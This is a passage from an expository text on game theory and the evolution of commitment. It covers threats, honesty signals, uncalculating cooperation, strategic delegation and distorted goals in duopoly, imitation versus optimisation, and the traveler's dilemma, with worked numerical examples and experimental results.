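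Bluffs may still work sometimes. *Credible Threats* (2025) develops a theory in which threats influence behaviour through the beliefs and emotions they produce, and finds that they can have dramatic effects where standard analysis predicts none. Reed and DeScioli (2017) review the wider theory in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*. It began with the game theory of credible threats and promises, and biologists and psychologists later took it up.

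### When two hot-tempered agents meet

In the ultimatum game only the responder has a temper. Suppose instead that two people dispute $10 and either or both may be hot-tempered. Two calm people take $5 each. When a hot-tempered person meets a calm one, the hot-tempered person takes $9 and the calm one settles for $1. Two hot-tempered people refuse to give way and both get nothing. Biologists use a game of this kind, called hawk-dove, to study animals that fight over territory or mates.

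If a share h of the population is hot-tempered and people meet at random, the average earnings are:

- Hot-tempered: 9(1 − h)
- Calm: 5(1 − h) + h, or 5 − 4h

A hot-tempered person earns $9 instead of $5 when everyone else is calm. This advantage shrinks as hot-tempered people become more common, and it disappears when they make up 80% of the population. Both types then earn $1.80, whereas everyone would earn $5 if the whole population were calm.

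More destructive fights would leave both types better off. If a fight also costs each side $10 in injuries, hot-tempered people earn 9(1 − h) − 10h. Hot tempers then stop spreading at about 27% of the population, where both types earn about $3.93. A hot-tempered person could avoid these fights by backing down whenever the other side looked angry enough, but would then lose to anyone who could fake anger.

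### Honest and dishonest types

In his 1987 paper, Frank studies what he calls an important class of market failures, in which people need to bind themselves to acts that will later seem unattractive. He uses a model to work out which tastes would help to solve this problem, rather than taking people's tastes as given. A simplified version uses the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two people meet by chance and can start a joint venture. Either can walk away, which leaves both with 1, the same as mutual defection. If they go ahead, honest people cooperate because cheating would make them feel guilty, while dishonest people defect because they maximise their own payoff.

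If nobody can tell honest people from dishonest ones, the dishonest earn more in any mixed population. If everyone can tell them apart at no cost, honest people enter ventures only with each other. Honest people then earn 3 when they meet another honest person and 1 otherwise, while the dishonest always earn 1.

Dishonest people can sometimes fake the signs of honesty, and checking for those signs takes time and effort. Suppose that checking a partner lowers an honest player's payoff by 0.2. An honest partner always passes the check, and a dishonest one passes 20% of the time. Catching a dishonest partner raises the honest player's payoff by 1, because the player can walk away instead of being cheated. If a share x of the population is honest, a check therefore adds 0.8(1 − x) to the player's payoff on average, before subtracting the 0.2. Checking is worthwhile only when x is below 75%.

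| Share of honest people | Share of them who check | Honest people earn | Dishonest people earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| 50% | All | 1.70 | 1.40 |
| 75% | About 73% | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 90% | None | 2.70 | 4.60 |

When honest people make up between about 29% and 75% of the population, they check their partners and earn more than the dishonest, so their share grows. Above 75%, checking isn't worth the cost, so the dishonest cheat every honest person they meet and the honest share falls. The population therefore settles at 75% honest, where some people check and others don't. Below 29%, honest people meet too few of their own kind to make up for the cost of checking and the dishonest people they fail to detect, and they die out unless something else brings them together.

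In this model, honest people survive alongside mimics, because mimics become more common when they succeed, which gives people more reason to check. Some critics object that mimics would destroy any signal of honesty. They are right about signals that are easy to fake. If dishonest people pass as honest at least half of the time, they earn more than honest people whatever the mix of the two, even when checking is free.

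At the model's resting point, honest and dishonest people earn the same, so honesty survives without outperforming dishonesty, although people sometimes claim more for the model. Both types do much better than if everyone were dishonest, when each would earn 1.

### Whether strangers can predict defection

In a 1993 experiment, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise cooperators. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) describe the design in *We can see inside*. The 99 participants, who did not know one another, talked for 30 minutes in groups of three. They knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma for money, so anyone who planned to defect had a reason to appear trustworthy. Defecting on a cooperator paid $3, mutual cooperation $2 each, mutual defection $1 each, and cooperating with a defector nothing. Each participant played with both of the others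 in the group and predicted what each would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

Sparks and colleagues ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of this study and two others. They measured accuracy with an odds ratio: the odds that a person predicts cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means that the predictions are no better than chance.

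| Study | Participants | Length of conversation | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002) | 143 | 10 minutes | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 minutes | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 minutes | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 minutes | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |
| All six studies combined | | | 2.19 (1.34 to 3.57) |

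The results varied a good deal, and study 1 found no ability to predict. Its groups were the largest, with three or four people in each, so participants may have learned less about each partner. The analysis left out people who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including these cases would have made participants look more perceptive.

Sparks and colleagues conclude that people predict whether others will cooperate better than chance but far from perfectly. An odds ratio of 2.19 means, for example, that someone who expects cooperation from 50% of defectors expects it from about 69% of cooperators.

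This accuracy is too low to support honesty in the model above. Suppose that an honest person passes a check with probability p and a dishonest one with probability q, that checking is free, and that almost everyone is honest. Compared with walking away, an honest person gains 2 if both partners pass, which has probability p², and a dishonest person gains 4 whenever they pass. Honest people therefore do better only if p² is greater than 2q. The dollar payoffs in the 1993 experiment give the same condition. No values of p and q with an odds ratio of 2.19 satisfy it, however strict or lenient the checks are. The odds ratio would have to be above about 6.8, and higher still if fewer people were honest.

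Real people have advantages that the model leaves out. They can choose among several possible partners, and the experiments provided some evidence that people felt more confident when their predictions were right. They also spend much longer than half an hour with their friends and colleagues. In Brosig's data, the few participants who already knew each other predicted every choice correctly. But acquaintances in study 1 were right 70% of the time, which is below the 74.5% expected by chance. Frank's explanation is therefore more plausible for people who can take their time choosing partners than for strangers who meet by chance.

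### Refusing to calculate as a signal

People may find it easier to see whether someone is calculating than whether they are honest. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives this example and explains it with a model called the envelope game.

Each round of the game has four steps.

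1. An envelope arrives that contains the size of player 1's temptation to defect. It is low with probability p and high with probability 1 − p.
2. Player 1 decides whether to look inside.
3. Player 1 cooperates or defects. Cooperation pays player 1 an amount a and player 2 an amount b. Defection pays player 1 the temptation, which is c_l if low and c_h if high, and harms player 2.
4. Player 2, who has seen whether player 1 looked and what player 1 did, continues or ends the relationship. If player 2 continues, there is another round with probability w.

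Both temptations are larger than a. Defection harms player 2 enough that they would rather have no relationship than one with a player who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

Suppose a is 1 and w is 0.8, so a relationship in which player 1 always cooperates is worth a/(1 − w), or 5, to her. The temptation to defect is 2 in 80% of rounds and 10 in the rest, which averages 3.6. If player 1 looks and finds a 10, she defects, because defecting is worth 10 and cooperating is worth 5. Player 2 knows this, so player 2 can't rely on a player who looks, even one who has cooperated so far.

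If player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks, player 1 has these options:

| What player 1 does | What she earns on average |
|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5 |
| Defects without looking | 3.6 |
| Looks, and cooperates only if the temptation is low | 2.8 |
| Looks, and cooperates anyway | 1 |

Player 1's best reply is to cooperate without looking. If she opens the envelope, player 2 will leave no matter what she does next, so the most she can earn is 3.6 on average, by defecting. Free information usually does a maximiser no harm, because it can ignore what it doesn't need, but here it harms player 1 because player 2 can see that she has it.

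Cooperating without looking can be part of a Nash equilibrium when the value of the relationship, a/(1 − w), is at least as large as the average temptation. If player 2 doesn't mind a partner who looks, cooperation requires a/(1 − w) to be at least as large as the highest temptation. Refusing to look therefore matters when the relationship is worth more than the average temptation but less than the highest one. If the relationship is worth more than even the highest temptation, nobody needs to care whether a partner looks. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner who could cut you out of one deal but would lose more by ending the partnership.

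People don't need to work any of this out. Hoffman and colleagues ran simulations in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, as they might through learning or evolution. They tried 50 values of a, with 10,000 random starting populations for each. Some populations settled on cooperating without looking, with enough players in player 2's role who would leave a partner who looked. Others ended with player 1 always defecting and player 2 almost always leaving, which is an equilibrium at every value of a.

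Hoffman and colleagues use the envelope game to explain love, and compare their explanation with Frank's. In Frank's account, people who are visibly in love have committed themselves to staying. Critics replied that evolution could produce people who are in love today and leave tomorrow. The envelope game assumes only that nobody can look at the costs while appearing not to, so it allows for people in love being able to leave. Weighing a decision takes time, enlarges the pupils and raises the heart rate, and may require revealing questions. Someone who asks for a prenuptial agreement, for example, shows that they have thought about the costs of the marriage.

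A mimic in this game is someone who can look in secret. With the numbers above, she would cooperate when the temptation was low, take the 10 when it was available, and earn about 7.8 on average instead of 5. Player 2 would lose by dealing with her. Hoffman and colleagues accept that no one has yet ruled out that people can learn to display love while still keeping track of what they give up for it.

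They also apply the idea to anger, which they describe as "punishing without looking". A person in a rage doesn't stop to consider whether revenge is worth it, which makes the threat of revenge credible. They credit the basic intuition to the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued in 1971 that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because that person may later calculate that cheating is better.

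Other evidence fits the theory without testing it directly. In one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated first. In another, people cooperated more with strangers who had just given them a gift, but not with friends who had done the same. If friends don't keep track of favours, one recent gift shouldn't change how they treat each other. A rival explanation, which some researchers have tested by putting people under time pressure, is that people cooperate by habit to save themselves the effort of thinking. That doesn't explain why observers should trust a quick decision more.

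Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the signalling explanation with two economic games. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the researchers measured how long participants considered the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. If they had only wanted to save effort, an audience should have made no difference. Other participants trusted the uncalculating cooperators more than the calculating ones, and the uncalculating ones were in fact more trustworthy.

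A later attempt to replicate the work failed, according to FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues made the attempt in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), where they repeated 26 online experiments and confirmed 14. They chose samples large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an effect two thirds the size of the original, so they would probably have found a real effect close to the reported size. They tested only one main result from each paper, and they caution that a failure doesn't necessarily extend to a paper's other results.

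## When rivals give way to distorted goals and imitation

Honest people, and people who cooperate without looking, gain because partners want to deal with them. An agent can also gain from a rival that would rather be rid of it, if the rival responds by retreating. Economists usually study this with a model that goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, in which two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus the firms' total output. If one firm produces q and the other r, the first earns q(120 − q − r).

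For a given r, this profit is zero at q = 0 and at q = 120 − r, and highest halfway between, so a profit maximiser's best reply to r is (120 − r)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 40 in equilibrium, because 40 is half of 120 − 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

### A firm that sells too much

Suppose one firm openly maximises its profit plus 30 for every unit it sells. It therefore maximises q(150 − q − r), and its best reply to r is (150 − r)/2, which is 15 more than a profit maximiser would produce. The rival maximises profit alone, so its best reply is (120 − q)/2. Each firm is making its best reply when the firm with the bonus produces 60 and its rival produces 30. The price is then 30, so the firm with the distorted goal makes a profit of 1,800 and the profit maximiser makes 900.

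Against a rival producing 30, the firm could have earned more, 2,025, by producing 45 instead of 60. But the rival produces so little only because it expects the firm to produce 60. When the rival gives its best reply to the firm's output q, the firm's profit is q(120 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 60, so the firm cannot earn more than 1,800. Economists call a firm in this position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed this kind of advantage in 1934.

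If the rival doesn't know about the bonus, it keeps producing 40. The distorted firm then produces 55, the price falls to 25, and the firm earns 1,375, which is 225 less than it would have earned by maximising profit. Like Jones's temper in Frank's example, the distortion harms whoever has it if nobody else knows about it.

An owner who cares only about profit can still get the 1,800 by hiring a manager who cares about something else. Economists call this strategic delegation, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied it in 1987. In this market, the owner could add 30 per unit sold to the profit and pay the manager a thousandth of the total. That comes to 3.6, so the contract costs almost nothing. But the rival has to see the contract and believe that it is still in force. Once the rival has cut back to 30 units, the owner could earn another 225 by secretly telling the manager to maximise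 profit.

The rival's owner can do the same. If the first firm's bonus is s and the rival's is t, the first firm produces 40 + (2s − t)/3 and the price is 40 − (s + t)/3. Raising s by 1 adds 2/3 to the first firm's output and lowers the price by 1/3. The first firm's owner gains from raising s until output is twice the price, which happens when 4s + t = 120. The best bonus against a rival with none is therefore 30. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's, both choose 24. Each firm then produces 48 at a price of 24 and earns 1,152.

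If the owners can choose only between no bonus and a bonus of 24, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the profit of the firm on the left.

| | Rival has no bonus | Rival has a bonus of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,024, 1,792 |
| Bonus of 24 | 1,792, 1,024 | 1,152, 1,152 |

Both owners choose the bonus and end up poorer, and only their customers gain.

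### Why some distortion nearly always helps

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) prove that this advantage extends beyond bonuses and markets. They consider any distortion of a player's goal that can vary in degree, such as concern for the other player, which can be positive (altruism), negative (spite) or zero. A player with zero distortion maximises their actual payoff. They show that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of distortion, some degree other than zero gives a player a higher actual payoff than zero does, provided that the other player has no distortion and can see the first player's.

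Evolution will therefore not leave a population of only payoff maximisers. If everyone else maximised their actual payoff, someone whose goals were slightly distorted in the right direction would earn more, and their type would spread. This holds for any process in which types with higher actual payoffs become more common, whether through inheritance, education or imitation.

A slight distortion affects a player's payoff in two ways. Let π be the player's actual payoff, x their own act, y the other player's act and d the degree of distortion. Then

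dπ/dd = (∂π/∂x)(dx/dd) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dd).

The first term is the direct effect of the player's own change of behaviour. It is zero at d = 0, because an undistorted player in equilibrium is already at the top of their payoff curve, where it is flat. The second term is the effect of the other player's response. The player's payoff need not be flat with respect to the other player's behaviour, so this term is almost never zero.

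In the two-firm market, a hidden bonus of s costs its owner s²/4, which is tiny when s is small. If the bonus is visible, the rival cuts its output by s/3. This cut raises the price by s/3 on each of the 40 units the firm was already selling, so the owner gains about 13 for each 1 of bonus while the bonus is small.

| Bonus per unit | Profit if the rival knows | Profit if the rival doesn't know |
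|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1,626 | 1,599 |
| 10 | 1,711 | 1,575 |
| 30 | 1,800 | 1,375 |
| 60 | 1,600 | 700 |

The theorem shows only that some degree of distortion helps. In this example, a small penalty on sales would reduce profit because the rival would expand, and a bonus above 60 yields less profit than no bonus. The words "almost every" exclude special cases, such as two firms whose sales don't affect each other's prices.

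The proof also requires that players can adjust their acts by small amounts, that payoffs change smoothly and that the equilibrium isn't at the edge of what players can do. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fails these conditions. A player who felt satisfaction worth 0.5 from cooperating would still defect, so the other player would have nothing to respond to. Long-repeated games cause a different problem because they usually have a continuous range of equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players would move to after a small change in goals.

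Heifetz and colleagues cite a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) for symmetric games with a few separate choices, in which players can see each other's preferences. In these games, a population of payoff maximisers is not stable if they play a symmetric equilibrium that is worse than the best symmetric outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007), a companion paper, treats the same distortion as overconfidence. A firm that believes the price is 150 minus total output, when it is really 120 minus total output, behaves exactly like the firm with a bonus of 30. Suppose the true price of a firm's product is α minus its own output minus b times its rival's output. If firms can see one another's biases, the population converges on firms that overestimate α by b²α/(4 + 2b − b²). The paper assumes b lies strictly between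 −1 and 1, but the formula also gives the 24 found above when α = 120 and b = 1. Firms with accurate beliefs die out, even though the surviving firms in this example overestimate α by a fifth.

In the same kind of market, a population of firms that differ in how they feel about their rivals' profits converges on spite when b is positive and on altruism when b is negative. Each firm ends up putting a weight of −b/(2 + b) on its rival's profit. At b = 1/4, for example, a firm would give up 1 unit of its own profit to reduce its rival's by 9. Heifetz and colleagues prove this convergence for nonzero values of b between −1/2 and 2/5.

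### How much the rival has to see

The results change when agents can't see one another's goals. Heifetz and colleagues report that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that an outcome can be stable only if it is efficient when everyone can see everyone else's preferences, but must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with actual payoffs when nobody can. Several other researchers also found that payoff maximisation is stable when preferences are completely hidden.

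The first finding seems to conflict with the two-firm market, where visible bonuses cut each firm's earnings from 1,600 to 1,152. The results differ because bonuses allow only a narrow range of goals. Suppose a new type of firm behaves like existing firms when it meets them but produces 30 when it meets its own type. Two such firms would earn 1,800 each, more than any other pair, and the type would spread. No fixed bonus per unit produces this behaviour, so the market stays at 1,152 only if such types can't arise.

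For the intermediate case, Heifetz and colleagues assume that firms see each other's goals in some encounters and in the rest know only the average goal in the population. If v is the share of encounters in which goals are visible, their formula gives a bonus of 240v/(9 + v) in the two-firm market.

| Share of encounters with visible goals | Bonus that evolves | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
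| All | 24 | 1,152 |
| Half | 12.6 | 1,396 |
| One in ten | 2.6 | 1,563 |
| None | 0 | 1,600 |

So distortions persist whenever visibility is above zero, but they shrink as visibility falls. Firms do better when they can see less, because each has less reason to try to intimidate the other.

A mild distortion can raise average profit even if rivals notice it much less often than they would need to notice a strong one. Against a profit maximiser, a bonus of 30 raises average profit only if the rival notices it at least 53% of the time. A bonus of 2 gains about 26 when the rival notices it and loses 1 when the rival doesn't, so a 4% chance of being noticed is enough. In the ultimatum game, an unrecognised temper cost the responder a whole dollar, but firms can vary their output by small amounts, so an unnoticed distortion can cost them very little.

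A rival may not need to know the distorted firm's goal if it can see how much that firm produces. Suppose the rival starts at 40 and the two firms take turns, each giving its best reply to the other's last output. The distorted firm, with its bonus of 30, produces 55, the rival cuts to 32.5, the distorted firm raises its output to 58.75, and the rival cuts to about 30.6. They soon reach 60 and 30 without either learning what the other wants.

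This makes visibility less necessary, but it also weakens the case for a distorted goal. A profit maximiser that knew its rival would adjust in this way could work out that it should produce 60 from the start, and earn the 1,800 without the distortion. The distortion helps firms that look only at the current period, or that can't otherwise convince a rival that they will keep producing 60.

A firm would do even better if it faked a distorted goal while still maximising profit, just as people may fake anger. Heifetz and colleagues allow for faking by studying players who lose more of their payoff the further the goal they display is from their real one. Distortions persist in this version too.

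### A firm that copies its rival

Rivals also give way to firms that calculate nothing. Suppose one firm imitates the best, copying its rival's output if the rival earned more in the last period and otherwise repeating its own. If it happens to be producing 50, a profit maximiser replies with 35, so the price is 35, and the imitator earns 1,750 to the maximiser's 1,225. The imitator then repeats 50 because it earned more, and the maximiser keeps producing 35 because that is still its best reply.

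The imitator can end up earning more than the maximiser even without a lucky start. If the imitator begins with an output of 30, the maximiser replies with 45 and earns 2,025 to the imitator's 1,350. The imitator then copies the 45 because it earned more. The maximiser's best reply to that is 37.5, and from then on it earns about 1,406 to the imitator's 1,688.

*Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, discussion paper 2005, final version 2009) generalises this to markets with any number of firms. Imitators copy the output of whichever firm earned most in the previous period. Optimisers choose the best reply to what the other firms produced in that period, so they look back only one period, like the maximisers in Dekel and Scotchmer's version of rock-paper-scissors. In each period, a firm has some chance of being able to change its output, and occasionally a firm picks an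 output at random, by mistake or as an experiment.

Without the random changes, such a market always settles where the imitators all produce the same amount, the optimisers give their best reply, and the imitators earn at least as much as the optimisers. In the two-firm market, the imitator can settle at any output from 40 to just under 120, and the two types earn the same only at 40. Schipper also shows that, with occasional random changes, imitators earn strictly more in the long run. This requires a condition that holds when the cost of each extra unit rises with output but can fail when that cost is constant, so in a market without costs it is certain only that imitators earn at least as much as optimisers.

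The optimisers in this model lose even though they face no penalty for calculating and know more than the imitators. An optimiser has to know the demand for the product and its own costs, while an imitator needs only last period's outputs and profits.

Schipper was testing Milton Friedman's well-known 1953 argument that economists can assume firms behave as if they maximised profit, because the market would drive out any that didn't. Schipper says he tried to prove this in his paper and failed. He explains the failure with the German proverb "the wiser one gives in".

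Schipper argues that more foresight wouldn't help his optimisers much, since an optimiser that correctly predicts a large output from the imitators still does best by producing little. In the two-firm market, copying the imitator would remove its lead, but the optimiser would then produce 50 and earn 1,000 instead of 1,225. Schipper concedes that his result would probably fail if the imitators remembered more than one period, because they might notice that they used to earn more and go back to what they did then.

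### Earning more than a rival and earning more

The imitator leads in this market because both firms sell at the same price, so the firm that sells more earns more as long as the price is positive. It can be far ahead without earning much. If the imitator happens to produce 90 and its rival produces 15, the imitator earns 1,350 and the rival 225, but two profit maximisers would have earned 1,600 each.

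Two imitators do much worse. Suppose both produce 40, and then one produces 45 by mistake. The price falls to 35, so the firm that made the mistake earns 1,575 and the other earns 1,400. Both earned 1,600 before, but the other firm copies the mistake because the firm that made it now earns more. With both at 45, each earns 1,350. Further mistakes push output up in the same way until both firms produce 60, the price is zero and neither earns anything. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that markets of imitators who make occasional small mistakes end up at the competitive output, where no firm could gain by changing its output if the price stayed the same. The firms in this example have no costs, so their competitive price is zero.

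Mark Schaffer asked in 1989 whether profit maximisers are the best survivors. He used a definition of evolutionary stability for small populations, where one firm's act noticeably affects the others. An act is stable if a player who chooses it never earns less than an opponent who chooses something else. In the two-firm market, that act is to produce 60. A firm producing 60 earns (60 − r)² more than a rival producing r, so it never earns less than its rival. Schaffer observed that such acts are the symmetric equilibria of a game in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus its opponent's, rather than its own payoff alone.

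Whether imitators would replace maximisers therefore depends on who competes with whom. Schipper's firms all sell in one market, so his comparison is always between imitators and optimisers facing the same price. Suppose instead that firms meet at random in many separate two-firm markets. If an imitator always produces 50 against a maximiser and two imitators always drive the price to zero, the average profits are:

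- Imitators: 1,750(1 − h)
- Maximisers: 1,600(1 − h) + 1,225h

Imitators earn more than maximisers only while their share of firms, h, is below about 11%, because above that they meet each other too often, like the hot-tempered people in the dispute over $10.

### How far an imitator can fall behind

Schipper's optimisers don't try to exploit the imitators. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, ask how far ahead of an imitator any opponent could get. To find the limit, they consider the strongest possible opponent, which has unlimited patience, never makes a mistake, knows the imitator's rule and first move, and tries to maximise its total lead over endless rounds.

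Duersch and colleagues study symmetric two-player games. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, the relative payoff Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x) is how much more the player of x earns than the player of y. The imitator copies its opponent's last act if the opponent earned strictly more, and otherwise repeats its own. They say imitation is subject to a "money pump" if the opponent's total lead can grow without limit, and "essentially unbeatable" if that lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single round.

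In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can use an imitator as a money pump. If the imitator starts with rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator then copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors, then rock, and so on, winning every round. Duersch and colleagues prove that, in games with finitely many acts, an opponent can exploit an imitator without limit if and only if the game of relative payoffs contains a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, meaning a set of acts in which each one is beaten by another in the set.

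One half of the proof is easy, because an opponent that finds the imitator inside such a set can keep beating it forever. For the other half, suppose that the lead grows without limit. The opponent gains nothing by letting the imitator win a round, since it could have matched the imitator's act and tied. It also gains nothing by waiting, so it can win every round, each time with an act that beats the one the imitator has just copied. Because there are only finitely many acts, the opponent must eventually repeat one, and the acts it plays from one use of that act to the next form the required set.

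No game with two acts can contain such a set, because two acts can't beat each other. Imitation is therefore essentially unbeatable in all symmetric two-by-two games. Duersch and colleagues illustrate this with chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

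Suppose the imitator starts by swerving. An opponent that goes straight gets 4 to the imitator's 1, but the imitator then copies it and goes straight in every later round. From then on the opponent can either crash, which gives both 0, or swerve and earn less than the imitator. Its lead can never exceed 3. Over ten rounds, three plans for the opponent give these totals:

| The opponent's plan | Opponent's total | Imitator's total |
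|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 30 | 30 |
| Go straight once, then always swerve | 13 | 37 |
| Always go straight | 4 | 1 |

An opponent that wants a high payoff should always swerve, in which case it ties with the imitator. But being "unbeatable" doesn't guarantee the imitator a high payoff. In the last row, it loses by only 3, which fits the theorem, but it earns a total of 1 over ten rounds.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an imitator that starts by cooperating keeps cooperating until its partner defects, and then it defects forever. This punishes the partner, although the imitator doesn't intend it to. Over ten rounds, a partner who defects at once earns 14 and the imitator earns 9. A partner who cooperates until the last round and then defects earns 32, so a partner who thinks ahead has a reason to cooperate for most of the game.

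The two-firm market has far more than two acts, but imitation is essentially unbeatable there as well. A firm's lead in one period is (q − r)(120 − q − r), which equals q(120 − q) − r(120 − r). Each time the opponent wins, the imitator copies the opponent's output, which raises r(120 − r) for the next period. That value can't go above 3,600, which it reaches when r is 60. An imitator that starts at 50, where the value is 3,500, can therefore never fall more than 100 behind in total. The opponent can gain that 100 by producing 60 once, but it earns only 600 in that period, when it could have earned 1,225 in every period by letting the imitator earn more.

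Duersch and colleagues show that imitation is also essentially unbeatable in many games about public goods, shared resources and arms races. But the result covers only two-player games and depends on details of the imitation rule. If the imitator also copied its opponent after a tie, the opponent could exploit it without limit in some markets where firms compete on price.

Two maximisers working together can exploit a single imitator in an ordinary market. In the paper's example, the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10. When the imitator produces 22.5 units, one maximiser produces 68 and the other produces nothing. The price falls to 9.5, so both active firms lose money. The firm that produced nothing did best, so the imitator copies it and produces nothing in the next period. The maximisers then produce 22.5 units each and earn 1,012.5 each. The imitator copies that output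 and the cycle starts again, with the maximisers taking turns to produce the 68 units.

The idea for the theorem came from an experiment by an overlapping group of researchers. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had more than 600 people play a two-firm market for 40 rounds against a computer. Most took part over the internet, where the only reward was a place on a public list of high scores, and others played for money in a laboratory. The price was 109 minus total output and each unit cost 1, so two profit maximisers would produce 36 each and earn 1,296 per round. Participants knew that they were playing a computer but not which of five rules it followed:

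- Best reply: give the best reply to the person's last output.
- Fictitious play: give the best reply to everything the person had done so far, weighted by how often they had done it.
- Imitation: copy the person's last output if it earned more.
- Reinforcement: choose outputs more often if they, or outputs close to them, had earned more in the past.
- Trial and error: keep moving output in the same direction as long as profit rises, and otherwise turn back.

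The researchers added some random variation so that people couldn't easily guess the computer's rule. People earned substantially more than the computer under every rule except imitation. They found it easy to exploit the computer that calculated its best reply in each round. Many learned to produce a large amount, and the computer responded by producing less. If a person produces 54 every round and the computer replies with 27, the person earns 1,458 and the computer earns 729. People made their highest profits against reinforcement learning, but that took a lot of luck.

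Nobody could beat the imitating computer by more than a small margin, and on average it earned more than the people who played it, although a rounding error in the program made it slightly less aggressive than the researchers intended. But people produced more against computers than against other people in a similar experiment, and the imitator copied them, so both sides made very low profits or lost money.

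## When every player reasons in the same way

Schipper's optimisers fell behind rivals that calculated nothing. Maximisers can also do badly when they meet only each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where each one defects without needing to predict the other's choice. In some other games, a player's best choice depends on what the other player is likely to do, and maximisers do badly only if they work through many steps of each other's reasoning.

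### Undercutting from 100 to 2

The economist Kaushik Basu devised such a game in 1994 and describes it in his *Scientific American* article *The Traveler's Dilemma*. An airline has damaged identical antiques that belong to two travellers, Lucy and Pete. The manager doesn't know what the antiques cost, so he asks each traveller to write down a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100 without consulting the other. If the numbers match, each traveller gets that amount. If they differ, the traveller who wrote the lower number gets that amount plus $2, and the other gets the lower number minus $2. For example, if Lucy claims $46 and Pete claims $100, Lucy gets $48 and Pete gets $44.

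Lucy's first idea is to claim 100, but she then reasons as follows.

1. If Pete claims 100, claiming 99 earns her 101 instead of 100. If he claims 99, it earns her 99 instead of 97. If he claims less, 99 and 100 earn her the same. So she rules out 100.
2. Pete can work this out too, so he won't claim more than 99. Against such a partner, 98 is never worse than 99, and it is better if he claims 98 or 99. So she rules out 99.
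3. Pete can also work that out, so she rules out 98, and so on down to 2.

Both travellers claim 2 and get $2 each. If both had claimed 100 without thinking, they would have got $100 each. Claiming 2 each is also the only Nash equilibrium, because with any other pair of claims at least one traveller could gain by claiming less.

If the manager allowed only claims of 2 and 3, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, since claiming 2 would earn more whatever the other traveller claimed. With the full range, no single claim is best against everything the other traveller might claim. Lucy's best reply to a claim of 100 is 99, and her best reply to 50 is 49. Claiming 2 is best only if she expects Pete to claim 2 or 3.

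### What the travellers must know about each other

Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, points out that a player can't maximise expected utility in a game like this without assuming something about what the others will do. Game theorists usually assume common knowledge of rationality, which means that all the players are rational, they all know this, they all know that they all know it, and so on without end.

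Lucy needs only her own rationality to rule out 100. To rule out 99, she must also know that Pete is rational, and to rule out 98, she must know that he knows she is rational. The argument must remove 98 claims before only the claim of 2 is left, and each removal after the first requires another layer of knowledge. A traveller can therefore calculate perfectly and still have no reason to claim 2 if she doubts that the other will follow the argument to the end.

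Suppose 20% of travellers claim 100, 50% claim 97, 20% claim 90 and 10% claim 2. A maximiser who knows these shares can calculate the average payoff of each claim.

| Claim | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 100 | 85.1 |
| 99 | 85.3 |
| 98 | 85.1 |
| 97 | 85.9 |
| 96 | 86.2 |
| 95 | 85.5 |
| 90 | 82.4 |
| 2 | 3.8 |

The maximiser claims 96 and earns more than anyone else in the population. The poor result in the traveler's dilemma therefore comes from maximising expected utility together with common knowledge of rationality, not from maximising alone. If everyone in this population became a maximiser and claimed 96, the best claim would fall to 95. If they all kept making the best reply to the previous round's claims, it would take 94 rounds for claims to fall from 96 to 2.

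A small doubt that the other player will claim 2 is enough to make a high claim worthwhile. Suppose Lucy thinks that Pete will claim 100 with probability p and 2 otherwise. Claiming 2 earns her 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, on average. Claiming 99 earns her 101p on average, because she gets nothing if he claims 2. So 99 is a better claim than 2 if p is greater than 2/99, or about 2%.

### What people claim

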